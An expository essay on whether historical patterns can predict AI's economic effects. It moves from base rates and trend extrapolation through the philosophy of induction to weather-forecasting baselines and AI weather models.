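# Whether past regularities predict AI-era change: base rates, induction and the limits of extrapolating from history

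## What does it mean to predict the future from the past?

Predicting the future from the past is a form of induction, which means using observed cases as evidence about unobserved ones. Farmers rely on it when they choose a planting date, and insurers when they set a premium. People who argue about how artificial intelligence (AI) will change work and economic growth rely on it too. Because AI is too new to have much of an economic record, they turn to the record of older technologies and reach conflicting forecasts.

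Economists at Bank of America made one such forecast about jobs in April 2026. They argued that the fear of mass unemployment is hard to reconcile with 85 years of labor-market data, because 60 percent of the jobs in the United States today did not exist in 1940. As Lichtenberg reported in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (2026), they pointed out that the Industrial Revolution, electrification and computerization all disrupted employment, and that new kinds of work appeared each time. They expect technology to create new work again because it always has.

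Another forecast starts from the growth of the world economy. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Crawford divides history into three ages by how people produced things. Output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age, and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. An economy growing at a hundredth of a percent a year takes about 7,000 years to double, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. Crawford writes that if the pattern continues, a fourth age would eventually bring sustained double-digit growth, and that AI is the best candidate for the technology behind it. Tamay Besiroglu argued a similar case in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth published in Asterisk, and called acceleration of roughly this order perhaps "something of a historical norm".

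Both forecasts could come true, since one concerns jobs and the other output, but they disagree about what kind of technology AI is. The bank's argument works if AI belongs with electricity and the computer, while Crawford's works if it belongs with farming and the engine. He suggests that production in a fourth age may depend on capital alone, with labor no longer limiting it, though he still expects people to move up into directing the machines. Displaced workers found jobs again in the past because producers needed them, which might not be true in such an economy.

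Both sides of this debate draw on history. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers made both arguments in a single paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The council opens with the Industrial Revolution, when growth in the industrializing nations pulled away from growth elsewhere, and asks whether AI might set off a second divergence. A few pages later, it cites the general precedent that new technologies create new fields of work.

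Past growth figures can support very different forecasts. The economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) compares that steadiness with the acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years and finds "two conflicting stories". Extending the 2 percent rate to 2100 implies an average income a little over four times today's. Extending the acceleration implies explosive growth, which Davidson defines as more than 30 percent a year, enough to quadruple output in under six years.

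### Regularities, base rates and reference classes

A regularity is a pattern in past observations. It may be a stable level, such as labor's share of national income, which the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in the 1960s as roughly constant. It may also be a steady growth rate, such as 2 percent a year, or a frequency, such as the share of April days with rain in a given town. Calling a pattern a regularity doesn't imply any explanation of why it holds. For example, AI developers have found that the performance of their models improves predictably as they add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data and computing power. People in the field call these relationships "scaling laws", but the Council of Economic Advisers cautions that they are observed relationships, not laws of nature, and "could someday end".

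A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose the question is whether AI will raise the long-run growth rate of the US economy. In a passage quoted in economist Timothy Taylor's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), Jones lists the great innovations of the past 150 years: electrification, antibiotics, the airplane, the internal combustion engine, the vacuum tube, the transistor, other semiconductors, the personal computer and the internet. Apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate, which gives a base rate of zero in nine. Crawford uses a different reference class, changes in the basic mode of production. It has two members, the coming of farming and the coming of industry, and growth was faster after both, which gives a base rate of two in two. AI could plausibly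 belong to either class, and counting past cases doesn't settle which.

Both numbers are less solid than they look. Crawford's class is tiny, and a technology qualifies for it largely by having reorganized civilization, so faster growth afterwards is almost a requirement for inclusion. The base rate for the nine inventions doesn't account for what would have happened without them. In a May 2026 talk with the same title as his paper, Jones raised the possibility that the great inventions kept growth from slowing. If so, each of them did raise growth, relative to the decline that would otherwise have occurred.

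Base rates suit yes-or-no questions. The simplest way to forecast a quantity is to repeat its latest value, which meteorologists call a persistence forecast. According to the Glossary of Meteorology, this is a forecast that future weather will be the same as present weather, and forecasters often use it as a standard for measuring the skill of other methods. It takes almost no effort, so a more elaborate method that cannot beat it is not worth much.

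Trend extrapolation means forecasting that a quantity will keep changing at its past rate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, that the method rests on observable data and has a reasonable record in neighboring fields. They add that it assumes continuity, so a forecaster who uses it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

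### What "going on as before" can mean

Both methods seem to predict that things will go on as before, but they can give very different answers. Suppose a quantity was 8 last year and is 16 now. If the level persists, the quantity will still be 16 in five years. If the yearly increase of 8 persists, it will reach 56. If the growth rate persists, it will double each year and reach 512.

| Years from now | Level persists | Yearly increase persists | Growth rate persists |
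|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 40 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 256 |
| 5 | 16 | 56 | 512 |

If *x* is the latest value, *p* is the one before it and *h* is the number of years ahead, the three forecasts are *x*, *x* + *h*(*x* − *p*), and *x*(*x*/*p*)^*h*. When *x* is twice *p*, the highest forecast is twice the lowest after one year and 32 times the lowest after five, so the choice of forecast matters much more over five years than over one.

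More data would help. A value of 4 the year before last would favor doubling, and a value of 0 would favor the steady increase. A long run of earlier values scattered around 12 would suggest that the jump from 8 to 16 means very little. The growth rate itself might also keep rising, and estimating that would take at least three observations.

Forecasters can truthfully say that they assume only that the past will continue, yet mean different things by it. People who say that technology has always created new work expect a level to persist, with roughly the same share of people in jobs even as the kinds of job change. Economists who speak of "business as usual" in growth expect the growth rate to persist, and at 2 percent a year average income doubles every 35 years. In Crawford's pattern, the growth rate itself rises from age to age.

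Even if forecasters agree on which of these persists, the rate they project depends on which period they measure. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the more recent data suggested a faster pace. Writing in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that models would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s if the longer trend held, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persisted. The best measured horizon at the end of 2025 was nearly five hours, about three doublings short of a 40-hour working week. Three doublings would take 21 months at the seven-month rate, but only 12 if each took, say, four months.

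A forecaster can also assume that a process, rather than a number, will stay the same, and the numbers may then change a good deal. Jones ran two sets of simulations on a model of automation. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. In the second, it breaks with the past, and Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years) applies everywhere in the economy. Even in the first set, growth rises above its historical 2 percent, though over a period that runs to 2160. Growth rises because automation yields new ideas, which yield more automation, but the tasks that machines cannot yet do slow the whole process.

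### Is it real, will it last, and what then?

Arguments from history often run together three questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether the pattern is real and is the one the argument needs. The bank's 60 percent figure describes only the kinds of job that employed people hold, so it could be true in a country with full employment or in one where half the workforce was idle. For unemployment, the relevant pattern is the one Kishtainy (2025) reports in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, that 200 years of technological waves have not led to ever-rising unemployment. The growth record has weaknesses too. Davidson notes that the steady 2 percent growth is less striking in England and Western Europe than in the United States. He also gives the steady trend more weight for the near future, partly because its data are more recent and of higher quality than the figures behind the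 long acceleration.

A real pattern can still stop, so it matters whether its causes will last. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a line to world population since the birth of Jesus and projected it forward. The line reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. As Open Philanthropy observes, they evidently meant this as a joke, but the pattern in their data was real. It stopped because women in most of the world had fewer children even as living standards rose.

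Davidson turns this concern into a test. A theory gives a reason, beyond the data, to extend a trend if it identifies a mechanism that explains the trend and will keep operating. For jobs, this means asking why displaced workers found new work. The Council of Economic Advisers allows that AI "could be the exception" if it comes to work as independently as people do, or if it raises productivity dramatically without creating new demand for labor. An article in Quartz (2026) goes further, arguing that the past cannot show what happens when a technology targets the capacities that kept human labor indispensable. Kishtainy is less ready to give up on comparisons with the past, because much of the economy is physical and an AI that could improve itself would still have to learn to cut hair and soothe toddlers. The two sides disagree about causes, and both could accept every figure in the employment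 record.

Better forecasting may not come in time, so people also need a way to decide what to do while they are unsure. Suppose someone looks at the 8 and the 16 and gives a probability of 60 percent to 16, 30 percent to 56 and 10 percent to 512. The probability-weighted average is 77.6, which matches none of the three forecasts, and about two thirds of it comes from the outcome the person thinks least likely. Whether to prepare for 512 then depends on how much money and effort preparation takes and on how bad it would be to have planned for 16. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about government. Defense planners draw up responses without waiting for agreement on the probability of a war, and two officials who accept identical forecasts may reasonably choose differently because they face different constraints and fear different mistakes.

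## Is there any reason to expect past regularities to continue?

A forecaster who extends 2 percent growth to 2100 and one who extends the acceleration of the past 10,000 years make very different forecasts, but both infer from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume asked what justifies this inference in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), and philosophers still have not agreed on an answer. Their attempts are useful to forecasters because they show what a projection from the past has to assume.

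### Hume's argument

Hume's main example is bread. Bread has nourished people in the past, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. He grants that everyone reasons this way and that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. But the claim about the next loaf follows logically from the claim about earlier loaves only with a further premise, roughly that the future will resemble the past. Hume thinks any argument for this premise must be either a demonstration or an argument from experience.

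Demonstrations, the proofs of geometry and arithmetic, establish things that nobody can deny without contradiction. A change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Hume can imagine snow that tastes of salt, or trees that flourish in December and decay in June. These may be extremely unlikely, but they are not impossible in the way a four-sided triangle is, so no demonstration can rule them out.

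The remaining option, an argument from experience, is what Hume calls "going in a circle". The inference from nature's past regularity to its future regularity is good only if the future resembles the past, which is the point in question. Bertrand Russell, in *On Induction* (1912), put the same objection in terms of time. People have some experience of what Russell calls past futures, times such as yesterday that were once in the future, and those resembled what came before them. An argument from past futures alone cannot settle whether future futures will do the same.

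Some philosophers accept circular reasoning here because they think a rule as basic as induction can only be supported by itself. But foolish rules can support themselves too, as Leah Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*. For example, a gambler might always expect the opposite of what has usually happened. If his method has usually failed, then by his own rule he should expect it to succeed from now on.

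Hume did not want anyone to stop predicting the future from the past. He wrote, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," and attributed such inferences to custom, a habit of mind that people share with animals. Scholars disagree about whether he thought these inferences were unjustified or only that reasoning does not produce them.

Habit can mislead, though, as Russell shows with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken's record of feedings is longest on the morning it dies. Russell uses the case to distinguish the fact that repetition causes animals and people to expect more of the same from the question of whether it gives them a good reason to. He asks only that induction make predictions probable, so he does not think a failed prediction refutes it. People who had seen only white swans could have been right that, on their evidence,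 the next swan would probably be white. But he finds no proof of the principle of induction either, and concludes that people must accept it on its "intrinsic evidence" or give up every justification for their expectations about the future.

### Which pattern should continue?

Hume's question takes for granted that everyone knows what it would be for the future to resemble the past. Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983), argued that this is far from clear. Pick some future date *t*. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and by this definition every one of them is also grue. So the record supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The first statement implies that an emerald dug up after *t* will be green,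 the second that it will be blue. (No emerald has to change color for the second to be true. The blue ones would have been blue all along.)

The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose a quantity has gone 2, 4, 8, 16 over four years. Doubling fits, with 2^*n* as the value in year *n*, and gives 32 for year five. But the following formula fits too, whatever number *c* stands for:

2^*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)/24

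The added term is zero in each of the first four years and equals *c* in the fifth, when the formula gives 32 + *c*. With *c* at −16 the quantity stays at 16, with −32 it falls to zero, and with 1,000 it jumps to 1,032. As Goodman wrote, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." More data would rule out any one of these formulas, but a mathematician could always write a longer term that is zero at every observed point.

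For arguments about AI, choosing which past pattern to project is a more pressing problem than Hume's. Hardly anyone in the debate doubts that the past is evidence, but the two sides disagree about which pattern to expect to continue.

Goodman answers that valid projections differ from invalid ones in how people have used language. People have successfully projected "green" many times and "grue" never, so he counts predictions that use "green" as valid. This describes well enough which predictions people accept, but it gives no reason to expect future emeralds to be green. It helps least with something new, where familiar words may cover cases that turn out to differ.

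Chemistry offers a less artificial example than grue. Until March 23, 1962, chemists had never got the gas xenon to form a true compound, and they regarded it as inert. Someone could have coined a word for substances that fail to react if tested before that date and react if tested later, and the word would have fitted every xenon sample on record. That evening Neil Bartlett combined xenon with platinum hexafluoride. The gas reacted because he tried a new reagent, not because its properties had changed.

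### Doing without a proof

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument but denied that it harms science. On his account, scientists make bold conjectures and try to refute them instead of extrapolating, and when a prediction fails, deductive logic is enough to reject the hypothesis behind it. This explains how scientists reject hypotheses, but it gives no reason to prefer one surviving hypothesis to another. "Growth will stay at 2 percent" and "growth will stay at 2 percent until 2040 and then reach 30" have passed the same tests, yet a finance ministry has to plan for one more than the other. Popper did allow that a theory is better "corroborated" if it survives severe tests. John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), sides with critics who find this unhelpful unless corroboration is a reason for belief. But if it is a reason for belief, Popper's account relies on induction after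 all.

Hans Reichenbach gave up on showing that induction will probably work and argued that it is the best bet anyway. He compared the forecaster to a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could. His rule is to project the observed frequency, so a forecaster who has seen 60 heads in 100 tosses expects about 60 percent heads in a longer series. The world may be too disorderly for frequencies to settle down, but if the frequency of heads does settle, anyone who keeps applying the rule will eventually get as close to the true value as they like.

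The weakness in Reichenbach's argument is the word "eventually". Suppose a rival rule adds 30/*n* to the observed frequency after *n* tosses. After 100 tosses it projects 90 percent heads where Reichenbach's projects 60. After 10,000 tosses the two differ by only 0.3 percentage points, and in the limit they agree, so his argument supports both. Reichenbach replied that his own rule is easier to handle and carries less risk, which is fair but not nearly enough reason to trust it after 100 tosses. Anyone forecasting the economic effects of AI has much less than a long run of observations to work with. Reichenbach also compared induction to casting a net in unexplored water, where trying is better than not trying. Henderson reports the philosopher Marc Lange's objection that this assumes nothing is lost by casting the net. A government that bets on a trend and is wrong can lose a great deal.

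Gerhard Schurz has revived Reichenbach's approach with results from machine learning. His "meta-induction" applies induction to forecasting methods instead of to events. The forecaster records how well each available method has done and predicts an average of their forecasts, weighted by past success. If the number of methods is finite, the success rate of this mixture converges on that of the best available method, whatever events occur. If a soothsayer really could see the future, the mixture would come to follow the soothsayer. Schurz observes that inductive methods have done best so far and concludes that it is reasonable to use them now.

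Critics have focused on this last step, from the mixture to ordinary induction. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, argued that it depends on an untenable premise about how closely one approximates the other. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, agreed that this premise is too strong but said a much weaker one is enough. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, has since raised two further problems with this step, so the matter remains open.

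Goodman's puzzle also applies here. A forecaster who projects "green" and one who projects "grue" have identical track records until *t*, so any weighting by past success must treat them alike when they first disagree. The weights can shift toward the correct forecaster only after the outcome is known. That is good enough for daily weather forecasts, where mistakes do little harm and corrections arrive the next morning, but it helps little with a change that happens once.

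### Starting from priors

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule, so they can say exactly how much a record should change someone's mind. They start with a prior, the probability they give a hypothesis before considering the evidence in question, and then apply Bayes' rule. To compare two rival hypotheses, they multiply the ratio of the priors by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each hypothesis. Suppose someone thinks "green" is 99 times as probable as "grue". Every green emerald seen before *t* had probability 1 under both hypotheses, so each observation multiplies the ratio by one. After a million emeralds the ratio is still 99 to 1, so the preference for green comes entirely from the prior.

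So the answer depends on how we choose the priors. We could give higher priors to simpler hypotheses, but Goodman pointed out that which hypothesis looks simpler depends on the language we start with. "Green" looks simpler than "grue" to us because its definition mentions no date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the term whose definition mentions a date.

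Norton finds the same difficulty in scientists' habit of drawing the simplest curve through their data. Which curve is simplest depends on the variables they plot and the family of curves they choose from. They would try an exponential for a growing population and a sine wave for a cycle, although either curve needs infinitely many terms when written as a polynomial. They choose well because they already know something about growth or cycles. Formal learning theorists defend simplicity differently, arguing that preferring simple hypotheses gets an inquirer to the truth with the fewest changes of mind. But this preference doesn't guarantee that the inquirer's current hypothesis is close to the truth.

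Many Bayesians accept all this. Colin Howson compared their method to logic, which takes people from premises to conclusions without supplying the premises. That comparison seems right. The method is useful because it forces forecasters to state how probable they thought a break was before they looked at the record, but it does not answer Hume. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* adds that Bayesians must also justify treating inductive support as probability.

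### No free lunch

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert worked out what follows for machine learning if a forecaster favors no hypothesis and treats every possible future alike. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) compares algorithms by their errors on cases outside the data they learned from. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms there are "as many" possible targets on which the first does better as targets on which the second does. Even cross-validation, which tests candidate methods on held-back data and picks the best performer, has no advantage across all possible targets over anti-cross-validation, which picks the worst.

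Suppose it has been sunny for ten days. One forecaster predicts sun for each of the next two days, and another predicts rain for both.

| Next two days | Correct forecasts from "sun" | Correct forecasts from "rain" |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun | 2 | 0 |
| Sun, rain | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, sun | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, rain | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The averages are equal because the table gives each row the same weight. Weighting every sequence of days equally amounts to assuming that each day is an independent toss of a fair coin. Under that assumption, a forecaster can learn nothing about the next day from ten sunny days, or from ten thousand. Anyone who adopts these weights has already assumed that the past is no guide to the future.

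They are also not the only even-handed choice. Suppose you draw 100 balls from an urn, putting each one back before the next draw, and all of them are white. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible sequence of colors puts the chance that the next ball is white at 1/2. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible proportion of white balls in the urn puts it at 101/102, by a formula known as Laplace's rule. Both weight the possibilities equally but disagree about what counts as a possibility.

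Wolpert does not recommend equal weights. He notes that as many priors favor one algorithm as favor the other, and in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) he presents the theorems mainly as tools for studying unequal weights. The theorems do establish that no method beats its rivals without some assumption about the world. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) reply that this is less damaging than it sounds. The theorems treat algorithms as working from data alone, but many standard algorithms also require the user to supply a model of the problem, so we can ask how well they do if the model is right. The theorems also leave Schurz's guarantee intact, since it holds for every sequence of events and needs no prior. But in most of the worlds that the theorems average over, even the best available method would predict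 little better than a coin flip.

### Looking for the warrant in the subject itself

To show where the assumption should come from, Norton compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. They have the same form, but the first is so safe that chemists rely on it after measuring a few samples, and the second is poor. They differ because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

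Norton thinks that there is no universal rule for extending patterns, and that each good inference owes its strength to some fact about its subject. He writes, "All induction is local." Russell had earlier made a similar point about swans. Someone who knows that color varies a good deal within animal species has a reason to doubt that all swans are white, even after seeing many white ones.

Hume would ask how chemists know that samples of an element are alike. They learned it by induction, which relied on other facts that they or others also learned by induction. Norton replies that tracing reasons back like this is ordinary scientific work, and that nobody has shown the chain to be endless or harmful. He admits that he doesn't know how it ends, and other philosophers doubt that he can avoid general rules altogether. His theory is therefore an unfinished answer to Hume, but it has the advantage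 of explaining why two equally long and neat records can deserve very different amounts of trust. The other replies leave that mostly to the forecaster's starting assumptions. Norton points out in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2022) that philosophers find it respectable to doubt induction in general, even though science owes its greatest achievements to particular inductions.

General doubt about induction cannsupport a prediction that AI will break a historical pattern. Hume's argument counts against every inference from experience. Someone who uses it to dismiss the record of new jobs must also set aside the evidence that AI can do people's work, since that evidence comes from what AI systems have done so far. The argument also doesn't favor any particular break. In the formula above, it gives no reason to prefer a *c* of 1,000 to one of −32, or either of them to zero. Predictions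 that growth will reach 30 percent and predictions that it will stay at 2 percent both need evidence about AI and the economy.

Norton's theory also suggests that forecasters should name the fact their projection depends on. If they rely on the pattern alone, they can only question whether patterns in general tend to continue, and nobody knows how to measure that. Once they name the fact, other people can investigate it. They may find that it is false, or that it holds only under conditions that are about to change (as the inertness of xenon held only for the substances chemists had tried on it). For jobs, a good candidate is producers' need for human workers. The long employment record is strong evidence about the next twenty years as long as that need lasts, but if it ends, doubling the length of the record would add little.

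## Why does "tomorrow will be like today" work for the weather, and for how long?

Norton's advice to name the fact behind a projection is easy to follow for the weather. Much weather comes from systems hundreds or thousands of kilometers across, which take time to pass. A high-pressure system 2,000 kilometers wide that drifts at 30 kilometers an hour takes almost three days to cross a town, and the town has settled weather for most of that time. The sea and the soil also store heat, which slows temperature changes in the air above them.

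Larger weather systems generally last longer. According to *Forecast Error Growth*, a page in the user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), forecasters can predict fronts and other small systems about two days ahead, cyclones about four, and the long planetary waves that define weather regimes about eight. These figures are for computer models that calculate how the systems will move. A persistence forecast doesn't account for this movement, so it usually fails sooner.

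### Accuracy and skill

Meteorologists distinguish accuracy, which is how close forecasts come to what happens, from skill, which is the improvement over a forecast that takes no effort. A forecaster who predicts clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will be very accurate and will have told nobody anything. The usual skill score is

(score of the forecast − score of the baseline) / (perfect score − score of the baseline)

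so a perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast no better than the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

The online guide *Forecast verification* illustrates the difference with an invented year of rain forecasts. The forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83 percent. But it rained on only 105 days, so always forecasting "no rain" would have been right on 260 days, or 71 percent. The forecaster was right on 44 more days than that baseline, out of the 105 it got wrong, which gives a skill of 44/105, or about 0.42.

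The two usual baselines for forecasting a quantity such as temperature are persistence, which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, and climatology, which uses the long-run average, usually for the time of year. A forecast's measured skill depends heavily on which baseline it is compared with.

### The one-half rule

We assume the quantity is a stationary process, meaning that its average *m*, variance *V* and autocorrelations do not change over time. The autocorrelation *r* is the correlation between the value now and the value at the lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks.

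Write today's value as *m* + *a* and the later value as *m* + *b*. The departures *a* and *b* each have an average square of *V*, and the average of their product is *rV*. Climatology forecasts *m*, so its error is *b* and its mean squared error is *V*. Persistence forecasts *m* + *a*, so its error is *b* − *a*. Squaring this gives *b*² − 2*ab* + *a*², which averages to

*V* − 2*rV* + *V* = 2*V*(1 − *r*).

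This is less than *V* only if *r* is more than one half. A correlation of 0.3 between today and next week is informative, but a forecaster who copies today's value does worse than one who ignores it, because copying carries over all of today's departure from the average, including the part that will have faded by next week.

A better forecaster carries over only a fraction *k* of the departure and predicts *m* + *ka*. The mean squared error is then *V*(1 − 2*kr* + *k*²), which is smallest when *k* equals *r*. This minimum error is *V*(1 − *r*²), which is never larger than the error of persistence or climatology. As *r* falls from 1 to 0, the best forecast shifts gradually from persistence to climatology.

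Suppose a town's temperature has a standard deviation of 5°C around the seasonal average and an autocorrelation of 0.8^*h* after *h* days. The root-mean-square errors are as follows.

| Days ahead | Autocorrelation | Persistence (°C) | Climatology (°C) | Best blend (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
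| 5 | 0.33 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Persistence, the forecast that the temperature will stay the same as today's, is more accurate than the seasonal average for about the first three days. If the seasonal average is 15°C and today is 25°C, persistence predicts 25°C for every future day. A blend of the two, which gives the seasonal average more weight for later days, predicts 23°C tomorrow, 20°C in three days and 16°C in ten.

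The errors in the persistence column rise more and more slowly because they have a ceiling. Once *r* reaches zero, today's departure and the later one are unrelated, and each contributes *V* to the squared error. This makes the total 2*V* and the root-mean-square error √2, or 1.41, times that of climatology. An extract from the centre's user guide, ECMWF (2015), gives the same ceiling for random guesses drawn from the climate record and for weather models that produce realistically varied weather. It also gives a more general form of the one-half rule, in which a forecast has the same error as climatology when its departures from the average correlate at 50 percent with the observed ones.

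All this holds only if the quantity tends to return to an average. A random walk has no such average, so persistence never does worse than a long-run average in this way.

A forecaster can exploit a weak baseline without meaning to. At a lead time where *r* is zero, a model with a mean squared error of 1.4*V* easily beats persistence but is much worse than climatology. Where *r* is one half, both baselines have an error of *V*, so a model with an error of 0.8*V* beats both, but the blend reaches 0.75*V* with one multiplication. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, examined the blend as a baseline alongside the other two, and on this arithmetic it is the fairest of the three. Climate forecasters have also used the idea for real predictions. Barnston (2010) describes seasonal forecasts in which sea-surface temperatures outside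 the tropics start from the previous month's departure, which then fades to 37 percent of its size in three months. If the autocorrelation fades at that rate, it falls to one half in about two months, compared with three days in the invented town.

### The baselines in real weather

Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) tested both baselines on global weather from 2017 and 2018 for *WeatherBench*, an early dataset paper on AI weather forecasting. They computed climatology from 1979 to 2016 in two ways, as a single average for all times ("plain") and as an average for each calendar week. The table compares the baselines' root-mean-square errors with those of ECMWF's physical model. The first row is geopotential (height multiplied by gravity) at the level where air pressure is 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometers up.

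| Quantity | Persistence, 3 / 5 days | Plain climatology | Weekly climatology | Physical model, 3 / 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of pressure level (m²/s²) | 936 / 1,033 | 1,075 | 816 | 154 / 334 |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up (°C) | 4.23 / 4.56 | 5.51 | 3.50 | 1.36 / 2.03 |
| Temperature at 2 m (°C) | 3.00 / 3.27 | 6.07 | 3.19 | 1.35 / 1.77 |
| Rain in 6 hours (mm) | 3.23 / 3.24 | 2.36 | 2.32 | 2.36 / 2.59 |

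Persistence beats plain climatology, which always forecasts the average for the year, even at five days, except for rain. Most of that success comes from the seasons, because a January day is closer to another January day than to the yearly average. Weekly climatology, which uses a separate average for each week of the year, beats persistence at both lead times for pressure-level height and for temperature higher up. Rasp and colleagues put the point where it overtakes persistence at between one and two days.

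Persistence works for longer with temperature near the ground. It still beats the weekly average at three days, with an error of 3.00 against 3.19, but loses at five. Putting these errors into 2*V*(1 − *r*) implies an autocorrelation of about 0.56 at three days and 0.47 at five, on either side of one half. The same calculation with plain climatology, which ignores the seasons, gives 0.85 at five days and makes the weather look far more persistent than it is. Even the lower figures are probably slightly too high, because the weekly average mixes day and night, while a forecast that copies the temperature from exactly three days ago already matches the time of day. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) later computed climatology separately for each day of the year and time of day.

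Rain is different because it comes in short bursts and most of the time there is none. If a band of rain has moved on, persistence is wrong twice, predicting rain where it is now dry and dry weather where it is now raining. By day three, the error of a persistence forecast is 1.39 times that of weekly climatology, almost at the ceiling of 1.41, so today's rain is almost no help in predicting rain that far ahead. For the next few hours, forecasters do better by projecting the movement of rain on radar, which assumes that the rain will keep moving as it has, rather than stay where it is.

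Even the physical model fails to beat weekly climatology for rain in this table. This result reflects the measure as much as the model, because squared error penalizes a well-predicted storm in slightly the wrong place more than a forecast of drizzle everywhere. Rasp and colleagues also warn that the rain figures in their dataset can differ considerably from observations.

### How far forecasts now beat both

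At five days, the physical model's error for pressure-level height was about a third of persistence's and two fifths of weekly climatology's. AI models have since improved on that, and ECMWF now runs one, AIFS, beside its physical model. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that AIFS's errors are typically 5 to 15 percent lower than the physical model's in the medium range, which extends to about 15 days. For rain, the gain is about 10 percent, so an AI forecast is as good as a physical one issued half a day to a day later.

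The advantage over climatology shrinks with lead time for both physical and AI models. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) reports ten-day errors in pressure-level height of 809 for a single physical forecast, 748 for Google's AI model GraphCast, and 622 for the average of an ensemble, a set of physical forecasts from slightly different starting states. WeatherBench's weekly climatology had an error of 816. The years and grids differ, so the comparison is rough, but by day ten the single physical forecast seems to have lost nearly all its advantage. It would still look skillful against persistence, whose error at ten days should be approaching 1,150.

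The ensemble average does better for the same reason as the blend. Where its members disagree, averaging cancels their differences and pulls the forecast toward normal conditions. An AI model can learn to hedge in a similar way. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model to minimize squared error favors smooth forecasts when several sharp outcomes are possible. Some of GraphCast's lead over the single physical forecast may therefore come from hedging. Hedging can't fully explain the success of AI forecasts, because AIFS also leads when ECMWF compares ensembles with ensembles.

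The accuracy of baselines such as persistence, which assumes that current conditions will continue, changes from year to year, and this complicates claims of progress. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found that six-day forecasts had reached their lowest errors yet in both hemispheres. Persistence had also improved slightly in the south, so easier weather probably helped there, but it had worsened in the north, which makes the improvement there more impressive. For winter forecasts three to four weeks ahead, the margin over persistence had recently grown, but largely because persistence did badly in winters without long-lasting blocked weather patterns.

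### The limit, and what lies beyond it

Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues cite estimates that forecasts of mid-latitude weather are useful for about 10 days in practice and could reach about 15 at best. Small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no longer useful, and no instrument can remove them all.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They adjusted the starting state of each GraphCast forecast for 2020 until the forecast matched the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86 percent, and the forecasts remained skillful beyond 30 days. But they needed data on the later weather to find these starting states, and nobody yet knows how to find them in real time. When they gave them to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 percent.

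Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), explains part of that gap. They found that adjusting GraphCast itself, instead of the starting state, improved the fit about as much. A close fit in hindsight therefore can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that helped both models, the two models' improvements became much more alike, which suggests that some of the corrections were real. The two-week limit may be too strict, but these results do not yet improve forecasts for next month.

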